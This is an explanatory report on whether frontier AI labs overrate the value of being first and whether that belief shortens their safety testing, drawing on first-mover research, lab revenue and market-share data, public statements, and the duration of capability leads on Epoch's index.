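# Do AI labs overestimate the value of being first, and does that belief weaken safety testing?

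## What does it mean to be first in AI, and what might it pay?

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the best available. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are the best-known independent ones, and Google competes with both. Many people who run or finance these companies have said that the first lab to reach a new level of AI will gain a lasting reward. If they expect too much, labs may be rushing models to market for a reward they will never get, and cutting short their safety testing. These tests check models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour before release.

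Anthropic and OpenAI both earn most of their income from businesses. Typically, a customer's software sends text to the model and receives an answer, and the lab charges by the token, a small unit of text, code or image that the model reads or writes. These charges bring in more than half of Anthropic's revenue, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), a digest of the prospectus the company filed before selling shares to the public. Individuals can pay a fixed monthly subscription instead. Labs also build finished products on their models, such as Anthropic's coding agent, which uses Claude to write software. OpenAI has carried advertising in ChatGPT since February 2026 because most people use it free. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) put its paying customers at about 100 million, or 8.5% of weekly users. The cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft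 sell Anthropic computing power, resell Claude to their own customers and also compete with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, and reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) put revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at about $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI, citing an unnamed source for the OpenAI figure. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts in full what cloud partners sell on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, as the Russian technology site iXBT noted in *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Even so, Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, now appears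 to outsell OpenAI. This could mean that OpenAI was a first mover and lost its advantage, or that Anthropic was a first mover and gained one, depending on what each company was first to do.

### First to do what?

Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery are management scholars whose work shaped research on first movers. Their handbook chapter *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012) distinguishes between the firm that first has a technology, the firm that first sells a product and the firm that first builds up a market. By convention, researchers call the firm that first puts a commercial product on sale the first mover.

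An AI lab is first to a capability when it has an internal model that can do something no rival's model can do. It is first to release when outsiders can use its model for that purpose before they can use anyone else's. It is first to win customers when people start paying for its model, and arranging their work around it, before they do so with a rival's. The same lab need not be first at every step. It may hold a model back for months to test it while a competitor sells a slightly weaker one, and a third company with better salespeople may win the customers. Outsiders can seldom see what a lab has not released, so a capability lead, the period in which one lab's model outperforms every rival's on agreed measures, normally refers to publicly available models.

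Labs do pre-release safety testing between building a model and selling it. A lab that thinks the order of release decides who wins has a reason to shorten that period. A lab that mainly wants the capability itself has less reason to rush the release, but it may be tempted to use a barely tested model in its own research.

Whether a company counts as first also depends on how broadly the market is defined. Lieberman and Montgomery disagree with the researchers Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis over whether Xerox was a follower in copying machines or the pioneer of plain-paper copying, and both descriptions are accurate. Anthropic is similarly hard to classify. It entered the broader AI model market after OpenAI, but CNA credits its early focus on coding with attracting business customers.

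### How an early arrival can pay, and a late one

A first-mover advantage is a gain that a firm keeps because it arrived before its rivals, beyond what its product would earn anyway. A lab with a plainly better model will sell more of it whatever the release date, and those extra sales come from quality. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare the pioneer's earnings with what it would have earned had it not gone first, which nobody can observe directly. Kubilay Cirik and Richard Makadok proposed in 2023 that researchers build this comparison into their studies, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip* (2026).

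In 1986, Lieberman and Montgomery discovered that they meant very different things by "first-mover advantage", as they recalled in *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages* (1998). Their 1988 paper, *First-Mover Advantages*, traced the advantage to a technological lead, early control of scarce assets and buyers' switching costs. They later added network effects.

A technological lead can grow over time, because a firm that has made more of something usually learns to make it better or more cheaply, and patents or secrecy then keep that knowledge from rivals. In AI, the equivalent is what a lab learns from training models and running them for millions of users, to the extent that it stays unpublished. Lieberman and Montgomery warn that such a lead is hard to keep where technology changes quickly.

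In AI, the obvious scarce asset is computing power. Labs must reserve much of it years ahead, before they know how much their customers will use. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion in Anthropic agreements over the coming decade. A lab that earns a lot early can reserve chips and data centres that a poorer rival then has to do without. But many of Anthropic's commitments cannot be cancelled or require payment regardless of use, and a lab that overestimates demand under such terms pays for computing power it does not need.

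Switching costs are the money and trouble of changing supplier, such as retraining staff, rewriting software or breaking a contract. There is little evidence that AI customers face large ones. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called Anthropic's revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". The company's prospectus gives a net revenue retention rate of about 900%, meaning that for every $100 a group of customers spent a year earlier, the same group now spends about $900, even after counting those who left. That could be because customers cannot leave, or because they are free to leave but have found many more uses for the product.

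A product has network effects when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, as a telephone does. A model sold by the token may not have strong network effects, since an insurer gains little from a bank's use of the same model. But a widely used model may attract more outside companies to build tools for it.

Lieberman and Montgomery think the advantages of following often outweigh those of being first. A follower can copy the pioneer, and can avoid its mistakes by waiting to see which technical approach works and what customers want. A change in technology may also let a follower enter the market while the pioneer is still tied to old equipment and habits. The economist Edwin Mansfield found in 1981 that imitators could duplicate patented innovations for about 65% of what the pioneer had spent, and that they had duplicated 60% of them within four years. Knowledge spreads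 through staff who change employers, published research and reverse engineering. A lab that publishes an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, gives its rivals more than most pioneers do. Across 46 major innovations, the average time before a competitor entered fell from nearly 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986.

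Studies of other industries have found mixed results for pioneers. Pioneers tend to have larger market shares. Among money market funds, for example, the first to enter held 29.2% of the market on average, the second 19.2% and the third 5.7%. But William Boulding and Markus Christen found that pioneers earned higher profits than followers for only the first 12 to 14 years, and lower profits after that. Golder and Tellis traced 36 product categories back to their beginnings and found that 47% of pioneers had failed, compared with 8% of the firms that became early market leaders. In UCLA Anderson Review, Lieberman concludes that "being first is better in some circumstances".

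In theory, conditions in AI do not look favourable to pioneers. Models improve quickly and buyers largely agree on what makes one better, and in such markets Lieberman and Montgomery expect newcomers to overtake a pioneer easily. Later researchers found that European pioneers of second-generation mobile telephony lost their advantages in both market share and profit when the third generation arrived. Samsung, by contrast, entered each new generation of memory chips before its rivals, charged high prices while it had the market nearly to itself, and spent the profits on entering the next generation early. An AI lab that did the same could stay ahead for a long time, even if each new model gave it only a short lead.

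### Three prizes under one word

Here, "the prize" means what a lab expects to gain by arriving first rather than later. People use "winning" in AI to mean at least three different gains.

A lab that is first may gain extra sales while its model is ahead, but these stop, or nearly stop, when a rival catches up. It may also gain a lasting share of the industry, which it keeps after rivals match its model because customers don't switch or because it controls something its rivals need. In a winner-take-all market, where one participant gets nearly all the gain, that lasting share would be most of the industry.

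Suppose, as an invented example, that a lab's lead lasts seven weeks and brings in an extra $100 million a week, or $700 million in total. Being first might also leave the lab with an extra ten percentage points of a market with $100 billion in yearly sales, which would be $10 billion a year. These figures are within reason. At their third-quarter rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together bring in about $108 billion a year, and an extra $100 million a week would add roughly 8% to Anthropic's sales.

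| Invented case | Extra sales | Compared with the seven-week lead |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million a week for seven weeks | $0.7 billion | 1 |
| Ten points of the market for one year | $10 billion | about 14 times |
| Ten points at the start, shrinking evenly to nothing over five years | $25 billion | about 36 times |
| Ten points for five years | $50 billion | about 71 times |

A lasting market share is worth so much more than the sales made during the lead that it matters even to a lab that doubts it will get one. A 1.4% chance that the lead produces the full five-year share would be worth as much, on average, as all the sales made during the lead. A 10% chance would be worth $5 billion, or seven times as much. Two people who agree that leads are short can therefore put very different values on being first if only one of them expects customers won in those seven weeks to stay.

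The table counts sales, which can make a lab look more successful than it is. According to Jin, in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* (2026), OpenAI has cut the prices of its latest models to gain market share, and it lost $10.9 billion on operations in the quarter in which it took in $10 billion. Market share gained by cutting prices is worth less than the same share gained by being early, and the cost of gaining it should be counted in any estimate of what being first pays.

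The table leaves out the remaining meaning of "winning", a decisive prize. Some people expect whoever first builds AI far more capable than today's to gain a permanent advantage, usually because they expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the making of better AI systems. Sales figures don't limit the value of this prize, and customers' habits have little bearing on whether it exists, so a lab leader could accept that the lasting share is zero and still race.

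### The argument in four links

The claim that labs overrate being first, and that safety testing suffers for it, is really four claims in a row:

1. Lab leaders expect a large prize for arriving first.
2. The real prize is smaller than they expect.
3. The expectation makes them hurry and test less.
4. A more accurate expectation would slow them down.

Each link in the argument can be false while the others are true. Someone who gave each of the four links a 70% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were, would give the whole argument about a 24% chance.

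Leaders may not believe what they say about the value of being first. A company that needs hundreds of billions of dollars for computing has a motive to overstate that value to investors, whatever it assumes in its own planning. If leaders are knowingly overstating it, they have no mistaken belief to correct.

Labs may also be right about the value of being first. Lasting market shares do exist in some industries, and nobody has ruled out a decisive prize. But accurate beliefs would not make the testing adequate. A dangerous model can harm people who are neither the lab's customers nor its shareholders, so a lab that estimated the prize accurately could still test less than those people would want.

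There are other reasons to doubt that expecting a large prize leads labs to test less. Race pressure, the incentive to move faster or test less because rivals may get ahead, can also come from fear of losing existing customers, or from computing bills that are due whether or not a model is ready. A lab might also speed up its engineering without cutting its testing. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns while demand for Claude was growing. This is one case, based on the company's own account, of a lab with a great deal to gain choosing to wait.

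Even if overestimating the value of being first does make labs hasty, correcting that belief may not slow them down. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of three racing labs. In it, making the contest half as decisive cuts the share of computing power that the labs spend on research from 50% to 8%, though Gan assumed the 50% and fitted the model to it. Real executives would first have to change their minds. Bolton's *Believing in First Mover Advantage* (2007) reported experiments in which examples of the drawbacks of going first neutralised people's belief in the advantage but did not reverse it, and in which contrary evidence was not enough to overcome it. An executive who was persuaded would still have rivals who were not, and computing contracts signed on the old assumptions.

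## What do lab leaders and investors say being first is worth?

In a 2023 pitch to investors, Anthropic said the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". TechCrunch obtained the slides, and AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) reported their contents. Anthropic, then two years old, hoped to raise $5 billion over the next two years. It planned to spend about $1 billion on a model ten times more powerful than any then in use, and thought such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy.

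This is a claim about a lasting share of the industry, but the quoted lines don't explain why the leaders would stay ahead. The income from automating so much work might pay for computing power that latecomers could not afford. Or the best models might help to build their successors, which would bring the claim close to a decisive prize. Anthropic called its planned model a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching", but AIwire connects that phrase with constitutional AI, a training method the company already used. The phrase is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic had recursive self-improvement in mind.

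Anthropic also wrote of "companies", in the plural, so it was offering investors a place in a small leading group, which is a weaker promise than a single winner taking the whole market. The dates were useful to a start-up that had found only half of the $300 million it was trying to raise, because they meant that the chance to join that group would end within about three years. Rivals were still catching up with one another in 2026. The slides are good evidence of what Anthropic thought would persuade investors, but weaker evidence of what its founders believed.

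SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, made a larger claim when it offered shares to the public in June 2026. Four months earlier it had bought xAI, Musk's AI lab, which makes the Grok models. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put its total addressable market at $28.5 trillion. That measure is the maximum revenue a company could earn, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI* (2026). Bloomberg's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) reported that AI accounted for $26.5 trillion, or 93%. The AI figure is about 245 times the current combined yearly sales rate of OpenAI and Anthropic.

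That figure doesn't show how much SpaceX would win, or how much more it would win by arriving early. SpaceX addressed that with a separate argument about cost. A company that produces tokens cheaply can afford to train more often and run larger models. Better models at lower prices attract more users, and SpaceX expects this cycle to strengthen whoever leads, so this argument is also about a lasting share. SpaceX concluded that the operators who best fit their models to their computing systems are "best positioned to win the AI race".

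But this advantage goes to the cheapest producer, which may not be the earliest. xAI released its first model in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT, so SpaceX could hardly have argued that the earliest lab wins. It told investors that Grok reached frontier level on a test of scientific reasoning within two years of its first release, faster than other leading labs had. If so, the older labs' head start did not keep a newcomer out.

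### A prize for countries

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written about a larger benefit of being first, one that would go to countries. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a model that came close to American ones at lower cost, raising the question of whether the US should still limit sales of advanced chips to China. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that the limits mattered more than ever.

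Amodei expected AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips, and if China could not get them, only the US and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. Because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones, he wrote, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". That advantage would be decisive, but it depends on recursive self-improvement. Amodei called it a possibility and thought it unclear whether such a lead would last.

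Amodei did not predict a single winning lab. He was sure that "multiple companies" in the US would have the chips. He wrote that every frontier lab regularly finds cheaper ways to train models, and that American and Chinese labs would soon adopt DeepSeek's. At the time, several companies could build reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, because the training method was new and a little spending brought large gains. He thought this would stop being true as everyone spent more, leaving fewer companies in the field. On this account, a lab stays at the front mainly by having enough money and chips, and an early start matters less.

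In a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic warned that the chance to "lock in" the lead over China might not last long. It asked for tighter limits on computing power for Chinese labs, measures to stop them copying American models, and faster adoption of AI in democracies.

People can easily confuse the race between countries with the race between companies. If the decisive advantage goes to a country, an American lab doesn't gain it by beating another American lab by a few weeks. A lab can still benefit from the argument about countries, because a government that fears China is less willing to slow its own companies down.

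### What Anthropic told buyers of its shares

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, which contains its prospectus, on 26 October 2026. In his commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

This is Mowshowitz's summary, and the company's own wording may be more careful. Even if the summary is accurate, it describes a penalty for arriving late more than a reward for arriving first. Someone could believe it and still expect three or four labs to close the loop at about the same time and keep competing.

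Anthropic also warned investors that any advantage might fade. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports the company's warnings that leading models may become less distinct from one another and that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to rivals without them. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists another risk, that the cloud companies that supply Anthropic's computing power could favour their own models in pricing and placement.

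Anthropic also reported that more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. This fits the idea that being first mostly brings extra sales while a model is new. But the share would also be high if loyal customers moved to each new Claude as it came out, so it doesn't show that customers would leave for a rival.

### Investors who back several labs

Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies, used to avoid backing direct competitors. Bloomberg's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) reported in February that Sequoia Capital, an OpenAI investor since 2021, was about to invest in Anthropic too. In *More VC Firms Are Investing in AI Rivals*, Mascarenhas reported that Sequoia had also joined a $6 billion fundraising for xAI, and compared backing rivals to buying an index fund.

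By September 2026, at least 95 investors held stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a New York Times report summarised in Shopifreaks' *Anthropic and OpenAI share at least 95 investors* (2026). WIRED had found in June that about 42% of OpenAI's investors also held Anthropic. Shopifreaks' *Roughly 90 investors are backing both OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes a venture capitalist who asked WIRED's reporter, "Why wouldn't you want to be in both Pepsi and Coke?" Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia also own part of both labs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Some investors have picked a side. *Norms fading, investors make bets on AI rivalry* (Torrence and Mascarenhas, 2026) describes Josh Kushner's Thrive Capital as supporting OpenAI over Anthropic.

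Investors who hold both labs may expect two lasting winners, as the comparison with Pepsi and Coke implies, or they may expect one winner and be unable to tell which it will be. In May 2026 the latest valuations were $965 billion for Anthropic and $852 billion for OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). If one lab took the whole market and the other became worthless, an investor who had bought equal percentages of both at those prices would break even once the winner was worth about $1.8 trillion. That is well within the companies' hopes, since Axios' *Why Anthropic and OpenAI want to go public* (2026) reported that each expects to be worth trillions. So holding both is evidence that investors can't tell which lab will win, but only weak evidence that they expect several winners.

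Funds may also have had little choice but to invest in OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies received over 60% of the money that venture capitalists committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026), so a large fund that stayed out of either would have been betting against much of its own industry.

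Investors' expectations are a poor guide to what lab leaders expect. A fund with equal stakes in two labs does well as long as the whole market grows, and it gains nothing when one lab takes a customer from the other. A founder whose wealth is in one of those labs cares a great deal about which lab gets the customer.

### What the labs have signed

Signed contracts should be a better guide to belief than statements because they cost more. Since late 2025, Anthropic has committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, according to Yeni Şafak. That is nearly 13 years of revenue at its sales pace in the first half of 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* lists two of the largest deals, at least $110 billion to Amazon over ten years and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX by 2029. SpaceX put $7.7 billion into its AI business in the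 first quarter of 2026, more than nine times what that business took in.

These companies evidently expect enormous demand, but that is little evidence of how much they value being first. A lab that expected five equal winners in a market worth trillions would also sign contracts for as much computing power as it could get.

Anthropic's history fits this reading. In late 2025, Fortune reported that it was spending much less than some rivals, while OpenAI had signed infrastructure deals worth more than $1 trillion. That August, Anthropic had told investors that it could bring in as much as $26 billion in 2026. It had brought in about $33 billion by the end of September 2026, so the forecast was too low even though Anthropic had reason to inflate it. That growth can explain why Anthropic signed for so much more computing power, even if its view of the value of being first had not changed.

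SpaceX's actions are less consistent with its claims. It told investors that control of chips, data centres and power would decide AI's future, yet it rents that capacity to a competitor. In May, Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month. Later agreements raise this to about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which Anthropic expects in December. Three months at that rate would bring in 11 times what SpaceX's whole AI business earned in the first quarter. A company convinced that the best-equipped lab will win nearly everything would presumably keep the equipment for itself. SpaceX may have more capacity than Grok can use, or it may expect to profit from renting it out whichever lab wins.

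OpenAI has shown that it will go second in listing its shares when it sees a benefit. In April, Axios described OpenAI and Anthropic as each hoping to list first. By October, OpenAI planned to wait until 2027 and see how the market received Anthropic, according to Yeni Şafak. OpenAI may see model releases quite differently.

### Why public statements are weak evidence

Most of these statements were meant to persuade. Anthropic wrote its pitch to raise money, and Amodei wrote his essay to win support for export controls. Talk of winning also helps labs hire, since many researchers want to work for the lab they expect to win. People who doubt the value of being first have the same motives.

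In an invented example, a listener thinks a lab leader is equally likely to believe or not believe that being first brings a lasting prize. A leader who believes it would tell investors so 90% of the time, and one who doesn't but needs their money might say the same thing 70% of the time. Hearing the claim should then raise the listener's estimate that the leader believes it only from 50% to 56%.

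Share filings deserve somewhat more trust than pitch decks, because investors can sue over misleading ones. But that legal risk also leads companies to list every danger they can think of. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that companies planning to go public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Anthropic's warning that models may become less distinct is therefore weak evidence too, since its lawyers would probably have wanted it included even if its executives were confident of a lasting lead. SpaceX cautioned readers against giving "undue weight" to its own market estimates.

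Labs' internal estimates of what a month's delay would cost them, and how much of that loss they could later recover, would be far better evidence than what leaders and investors say, but labs don't normally publish them.

Of the statements below, only Anthropic's 2023 pitch ties a lasting lead to having the best models by a particular date.

| Speaker | Date | Claim | Prize | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
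| Anthropic, via AIwire | April 2023 (date of report) | Nobody will catch the makers of the best 2025/26 models | Lasting share, for a small group of labs | Investors |
| Amodei | January 2025 | A temporary American lead could become durable | Decisive prize, for countries | Policymakers and the public |
| Anthropic | 2025 or 2026 | Time to lock in the lead over China is limited | Lasting or decisive lead, for countries | Policymakers |
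| SpaceX | June 2026 | Cheaper tokens reinforce leadership in a $26.5 trillion market | Lasting share, for the cheapest producer | Buyers of its shares |
| Unnamed venture capitalist, via Shopifreaks | June 2026 | Owning both labs is like owning Pepsi and Coke | Lasting shares for several labs | Readers of WIRED |
| Anthropic, via Yeni Şafak | October 2026 | Leading models may become less distinct | Mostly extra sales | Buyers of its shares |
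| Anthropic, as Mowshowitz reads it | October 2026 | Without recursive self-improvement, the company loses to rivals | Possibly decisive | Buyers of its shares |

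## How long have leads lasted, and when have they paid?

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and for 352 days no lab released a model that scored higher on the index kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ended that lead on 29 February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models held first place, and the median stay was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest stay after GPT-4's, at 98 days.

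The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A plain average would mislead, because few models have taken every benchmark and the older ones have become too easy to tell good models apart. Epoch AI instead estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and a capability for each model, choosing the values that best fit all the scores at once. In simplified form:

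expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − d)))

Here C is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores rise with capability. On a hypothetical benchmark with d = 150 and s = 0.2, models at 145, 150, and 155 would score about 27%, 50%, and 73%. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) is at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) is at 150. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

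Epoch's index measures general ability, so a model that is excellent at one kind of work can score low. Labs can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Epoch counts any increase in the top score, however small, as a change of leader. Since GPT-4, the average record has raised the top score by only about two points, which is often within the margin of error. Epoch says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only clear differences. It also recalculates old scores as new results arrive. In an earlier edition of its figures, Claude Fable 5 narrowly failed to beat GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026, but in a later edition it narrowly beat it.

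Seven weeks understates how long a company stays ahead, because OpenAI often replaced its own model at the top. The dates in Epoch AI's list of record-setting models show nine changes of company:

| Company in front | From | Until | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 29 February 2024 | 352 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 9 April 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 20 June 2024 | 72 |
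| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 200 |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 9 June 2026 | 180 |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | No new record by early August 2026 | At least 54 |

The median lead lasted 78 days, excluding GPT-4's year-long lead and Anthropic's ongoing one. OpenAI led for 668 of the 831 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5, or about 80%.

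How long a lab had a given level of capability to itself may matter more for sales. Rival companies typically matched or beat the scores of Claude 3 Opus and the next 15 record-setting models within about 90 days. The gap ranged from 16 days for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 216 days for OpenAI's o3, though xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3 after 84 days. In the earlier invented example, a 13-week lead would bring in $1.3 billion instead of $0.7 billion.

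Anthropic predicted in its 2023 pitch deck that the makers of the best models of 2025 and 2026 would pull away from everyone else. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set every record in the table, so the idea of a small leading group has held up, but others have stayed close behind. Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot released in July 2026, scored higher than the model that held the record in February.

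### When anyone can run an equal model

Once an open-weight model reaches a given level, any company with enough chips can run it and sell access to it. Epoch AI measured how long open-weight models took to catch up with the best model in the world, for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the latest date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. Epoch re-estimated the index many times from randomly resampled scores, and treated the two models as level if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of these runs.

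Open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four months on average, or by six if they have to score strictly higher. The lag had been three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so open-weight models have not been catching up. The average gap on any given day was eight points. If five points still correspond to a doubling of task length, the best closed models could complete tasks about three times as long as the best open-weight models could.

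The true gap may be larger, because makers of open-weight models seem to tune them harder to public benchmarks and closed labs don't always release their best models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found a similar gap. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but was still well behind Claude Fable 5. Chinese labs make many of the strongest open-weight models, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models in general had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14.

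### From o1 to DeepSeek R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, its first reasoning models. They scored about 136 and 137 on Epoch's index, while the previous leader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had scored 130. The top score had risen by only about four points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI said little about how it had trained the new models.

DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, as an open-weight model 130 days later. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), by law professors Arbel and Tokson, argues that OpenAI's release itself helped its rivals. Researchers had long suspected that letting a model work longer on its answer would improve it, but nobody outside OpenAI knew whether this would work at scale. Once OpenAI showed that it did, other labs could put their effort into an approach they knew worked.

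R1 did not catch up completely. It scored just under 140, ahead of o1-preview but behind the full o1, which OpenAI had released in December and which scored nearly 143. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reached a similar conclusion using a separate benchmark, on which R1 was the first really capable open reasoning model but still fell short. In Epoch's list, the first open-weight model to pass o1 was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 in July 2025, seven months after o1's release. Google, a closed competitor, had passed o1 in March.

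Four months is therefore a fair estimate of how long the lead on the idea lasted, but too short for the lead on the best version of it. The estimate also starts from the day OpenAI made the method public. OpenAI had the method before then, and DeepSeek may have been working on its own version before September.

Arbel and Tokson describe other ways competitors acquire a leader's knowledge. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use as training material. Arbel and Tokson want to persuade American policymakers that there is no race with China to win, but they acknowledge that some technological leads last for decades. Their examples are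 stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where the advantage comes from factories and unwritten manufacturing skill.

### Prices

A lab can charge extra for a capability while it is the only seller. GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's main model, was on sale by August 2025 and scored higher on Epoch's index than Gemini 2.5 Pro had when it set the record in March. Small models cost less to run, so buyers who needed that level of capability no longer had to pay for the best model on the market.

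Ramp handles card and invoice payments for more than 70,000 American businesses and publishes what they spend on AI. Their AI spending rose by 1.65% in October 2026, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) by Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian. *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that the average price these businesses paid per million tokens fell by 21%. If the two figures cover the same purchases, the businesses used about 29% more tokens for almost the same total cost. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Mert Demirer and colleagues, 2025) similarly estimated that a 1% price cut raises the use of a model by only slightly more than 1%.

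An average price also falls when customers move to cheaper models, so the 21% is not purely a price cut. Kharazian, in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* (2026), thinks lower prices for the best models are the main cause, along with better and more efficient models at every level. A lab therefore can't keep its revenue growing just by keeping its customers. It must also get them to use its models for more work or sell them a newer model at a higher price.

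### Companies that build on models

Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, has published the longest data series on which AI suppliers large and medium-sized companies use. It estimated that OpenAI's share of this market fell from 50% at the end of 2023, when GPT-4 still led, to 25% by the middle of 2025. Anthropic then had 32% and Google 20%. DeepSeek had 1% despite the attention R1 had received, so matching a leader's model did not by itself bring in many customers.

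Menlo's 2024 report, quoted in Willison (2024), put OpenAI's share at 34% in late 2024 and said its early advantage had "eroded somewhat". Anthropic's share had doubled from 12% to 24% as some companies moved from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best model. Companies that changed models cited security and safety (46%) more often than performance (42%), though they may have mostly meant protecting their data.

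OpenAI's share kept falling after it released the first reasoning models, from 34% to 25%, even though it had the biggest technical lead since GPT-4. It might have lost more without the new models, so the decline is poor evidence that they were worthless to it.

OpenAI's sales appear to have grown even as its market share fell. According to BigDATAwire, which carried Menlo's announcement, companies' spending on language models rose from $3.5 billion in November 2024 to $8.4 billion by mid-2025. If spending followed Menlo's shares, which measure usage, OpenAI's sales in this market rose from about $1.2 billion to $2.1 billion. At its old 50% share, they would have been $4.2 billion. A lab that had expected to keep half the market would therefore have earned half of what it expected, despite growing by about 75%.

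Ramp's figures are more recent. They show the percentage of businesses that paid each lab anything in a given month. The table gives the figures as Ramp first published them:

| Month | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 35.8% | 14.3% |
| January 2026 | 35.9% | 19.5% |
| April 2026 | 32.3% | 34.4% |
| September 2026 | 40.6% | 43.8% |
| October 2026 | 40.6% | 44.8% |

The 2025 row is from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025), and the January row is from Kharazian's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported the April figures, the first in which Anthropic was ahead. Anthropic's figure was under 1% in mid-2023, according to VentureBeat (2026). Ramp has since revised its October 2025 figures to 40.6% for OpenAI and 16.6% for Anthropic, so much of OpenAI's apparent recovery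 after April is probably due to a change in how Ramp counts.

On the revised figures, OpenAI had the same share of these businesses in October 2026 as a year earlier, but it had lost first place. Ramp's index leaves out how much each business spends, and Ramp's customers are mostly American (The Decoder, 2026). The index may also miss AI services bundled with other software, which could explain why Google had only 4.5% of businesses in January.

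OpenAI has done better among the largest companies. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, surveyed technology chiefs at 100 of the world's 2,000 biggest companies. Of these companies, 78% used OpenAI's models in live products or operations, and 44% used Anthropic's. OpenAI received about 56% of their spending on models. The technology chiefs expected that share to fall only slightly, to 53%, in 2026, with 18% each for Anthropic and Google, according to The Decoder.

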